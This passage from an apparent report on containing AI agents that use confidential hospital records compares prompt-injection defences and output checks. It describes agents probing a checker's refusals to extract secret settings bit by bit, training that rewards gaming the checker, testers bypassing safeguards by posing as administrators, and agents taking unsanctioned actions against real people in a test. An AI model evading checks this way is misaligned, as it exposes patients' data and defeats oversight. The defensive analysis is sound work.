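The policy checks seem to account for much of the loss in task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands report in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that switching them on halves the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completes. SPA's completion rate fell from 53% to 29% when Girrens and Wang turned on its flow control, mainly because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside data. A stronger model recovered some of the loss in FIDES, where replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised completion of the travel tasks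 from 41% to 68%.

AgentDojo's tasks are also easier than much real work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on tasks that change as the agent works. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but only 53% on AgentDyn, and the share of successful attacks rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. A test in which no attacks succeed can also mislead. In *The Same Zero* (2026), an agent protected only by a carefully worded prompt resisted every attack in the paper's own test because the model happened to refuse, but 1.9% of attacks on the same set-up succeeded on AgentDojo.

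The formal guarantees have gaps as well. FIDES controls direct flows of data, but an observer could still learn something from which tools the agent uses and in what order. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss an indirect flow when a secret determines which part of a program runs. They built a small programming language for agents that tracks these flows, with computer-checked proofs. An agent written in it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks.

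A fixed plan cannot guarantee that the data are true. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, which kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps to the plan, but a fake cookie notice could still trick the agent into taking a branch that the plan allowed. The hospital's agent could similarly follow a good plan and count false records.

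For an output check, it may be more useful to trace the data after the agent has finished. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs the path information took from its source to the point where it left. In 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5% of these flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score on the two measures was 0.93, against 0.52 for a method like FIDES. This comparison is limited because the researchers designed the test themselves, and the FIDES-like method is meant to block actions during a run, not audit them afterwards. But a checker could use such a trace to see which records lay behind the sentence about the elderly man.

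### People and agents as authors

Several practices from research data centres suit agents at least as well as people. The most important is having a single exit for data, but an agent may have a second exit that is easy to overlook. If its language model runs on an outside company's computers, parts of the records go to that company with every query, before anyone checks an output. The Institute for Research Software's *GenAI and Data Governance for Researchers* treats this as a form of sharing, and notes that records remain personal data even when codes replace the names. The hospital should therefore run the model inside its own environment or get approval for the company to receive the records.

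Researchers keep their output requests small to get them back sooner. Delay doesn't give an agent the same incentive, but the hospital can set a size limit and have a program reject anything larger. Research data centres check risky outputs more strictly, and the hospital should go further with agents, because regression coefficients are labelled "safe" on the assumption that the project is genuine. A separate checker still helps, unless it is another copy of the agent's model, which would probably miss the same problems. The hospital can keep better records of an agent's work than of a person's, because it can log every command.

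Requiring an argument for each exception is still sensible, but it no longer keeps exceptions rare when AI agents make the requests. Most researchers argue only for results that matter to them, because writing a case takes time. An agent can write a fluent case for every refused cell within seconds.

Agents also lack most of the motives that keep researchers careful. The data holder cannot presume an agent's good faith, and an agent has no career to protect. The hospital can shut an agent down, but a new copy can start work a minute later with no information about the shutdown. Researchers remember a refusal, while an agent may repeat the mistake in its next job unless someone changes its instructions. The Virtual Microdata Laboratory's success in training 800 people is therefore weak evidence about how agents will behave.

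Finally, research data centres rely on receiving few requests. If checkers spent even three minutes on each of 10,000 outputs a day, the work would take 500 hours, or the whole working day of about 67 people.

### Sponsors and quotas

One way to restore some of the missing incentives is to make a person responsible for the agent, as accredited researchers at ONS already are for colleagues without accreditation. The doctor could sponsor the agent. She would read each request before it goes to the checker, argue for any exception herself, and lose her own access if she was careless.

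The hospital should ask the sponsoring doctor why a result matters, but get the numbers from its own program. She knows whether the paper needs separate figures for the eye ward, but she does not know that the 12 readmissions involve only eight patients unless someone counts them.

The arrangement could easily become a formality. A sponsor can approve requests without reading them, or sign an argument the agent wrote. Having a named person responsible for the account did not prevent the thefts at UK Biobank. A checker can guard against this by phoning the sponsor and asking about the output. The hospital can also limit how many requests one person may sponsor. A sponsor who needs 15 minutes to read a request properly and has two hours a day can sponsor eight requests a day.

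A quota would enforce such a limit. The hospital might allow each sponsor 20 requests a month, so that sponsors have to choose the results that matter. It should apply the quota to sponsors instead of agents, because anyone can start more agents. Refused requests should count, or an agent could keep trying without using up the quota. The quota also has to cover the number of figures, because an agent could otherwise put 500 tables in one request.

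A quota lowers the number of requests again, which restores some of the care that people take when requests are scarce. But it doesn't make an agent honest, and a dishonest sponsor could still use one of her 20 requests to extract a single fact about one patient.

### What an agent can learn from a refusal

An agent could use a checker's verdicts and explanations to learn how the check works, including settings that the data holder keeps secret, such as the p in the p% test. If p is a whole number from 1 to 32, an agent that can choose its tables freely needs five yes-or-no verdicts to find p, since each verdict can halve the remaining possibilities.

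A verdict can also reveal something about the records. If the hospital refuses a table because a cell is too small, whoever sees the refusal learns that few patients are in that cell. Garby and colleagues describe a similar weakness in CaMeL. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so a program with unlimited retries could extract the secret one bit at a time.

Girrens and Wang designed SPA to avoid this kind of feedback. The model writes one complete plan for each request and receives no report of whether the plan failed the check, so it cannot keep revising an unsafe plan until one passes. FIDES, by contrast, notifies the agent of blocked actions, so the agent can look for another way to finish the task. This approach is more useful when the agent is honest. A hospital could compromise by explaining refusals to the sponsor and telling the agent only which items to drop.

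The risk is greater if a developer uses the checker's verdicts to train the agent. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are disclosive, and the checker catches 80 of those. Training that rewards the agent for each released output would discourage outputs like those 80, but it would reward the 20 that the checker missed as much as the harmless ones. The agent might then replace half of the 80 with safe outputs and half with disclosive outputs of the kind the checker misses. Refusals would fall from 80 to zero, which would look like a great improvement, but disclosive releases would triple from 20 to 60.

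An agent could learn to satisfy the checker without producing safer outputs, though nobody seems to have measured this with a real output check. This could happen without the agent intending it, for example if an operator keeps whichever instructions get the most outputs approved. A data holder can reduce the risk by forbidding developers to train on its decisions, and by having a second team recheck a random sample of released outputs and keep the results from the agent's developers. If refusals fall but the second team finds as many problems as before, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the checker.

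### Guidance on agent environments

In 2026, after several agents had escaped the limits of their tests, governments began publishing detailed advice on containing them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for American organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies recommend giving an agent access only to what its task requires and routing its network connections through a monitored gateway, to a fixed list of addresses where possible. Agents should communicate with one another only through intended channels, and organisations should expect them to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing such test environments.

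The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take, so they do not count a leak caused mainly by planted text. That distinction is useful for studying how agents behave, but a hospital should record both kinds of leak, because both expose patients' information.

In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, which recommends human oversight, tested emergency shutdowns, and passwords and keys that expire quickly. It warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance is for organisations that test agents' cyber abilities and does not cover agents in everyday use.

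The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's security team noticed because unusual amounts of data were leaving the research systems, which is a good reason to monitor outgoing data even when nobody expects an output. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them before resuming most of its work.

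This advice mainly concerns the environment, so a hospital that followed it would still need its own way to vet the table and the report. Research data centres seem to have published little about agents so far. For researchers who use AI to write code or summarise text, the Institute for Research Software advises using approved tools and checking data agreements first. A centre that admits agents would also have to specify who may sponsor one, which outputs it may submit and what its logs must contain.

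### Combining rules and judgement

The best argument for fixed rules is that an agent cannot get round them by persuasion. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's security testers routinely bypassed safeguards that relied on prompts or on a second model's judgement, often just by claiming to be administrators or by making slightly bolder requests each time. The testers were people manipulating agents, but an agent could try the same methods on a model that checks its outputs, and perhaps on a tired human checker. If the minimum count is ten patients, a program will reject a table with a count of eight, however good the agent's argument is. It will also do so immediately and at any hour, which matters when an agent can submit thousands of outputs a day.

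But a rule covers only what its author thought of. In one test in *The Same Zero*, a security rule checked an email's recipient field under several possible names, all singular. AgentDojo's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the rule checked none of the addresses. A person reading the email would have seen them immediately. Similarly, no rule about numbers would catch the sentence about the elderly man in the hospital's report. People are also better at handling new kinds of output and at using knowledge from outside the data, such as a newspaper story about a patient.

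The two approaches can be combined by restricting what an agent may submit without human review. Costa and colleagues rank answers by how much information they can hold. A yes-or-no answer holds one bit and a choice from eight wards holds three, while free text has no fixed limit. Their system, FIDES, can let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text but block it from acting on a full sentence from the same source. They left this feature out of the AgentDojo test, so its practical benefit is still uncertain.

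The hospital could apply the same idea to releases. A program would decide whether to release tables with fixed rows and rounded counts, and regressions using variables from an approved list, provided that the program calculated the results itself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks, and most of these outputs would fit that description. People would review scripts, prose, models and unfamiliar statistics, but only if the sponsor asked for them.

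Human review must not become a way round the rules. If the program refuses to release the eye ward's figures, the agent should not be able to put them in a paragraph and send it to a checker who doesn't know about the refusal. Checkers need a list of everything the program has refused for the same project, and only the sponsor should be able to reopen a decision. The number of automatic answers also needs a limit, because an agent that gets 10,000 yes-or-no answers a day can still take out 10,000 bits.
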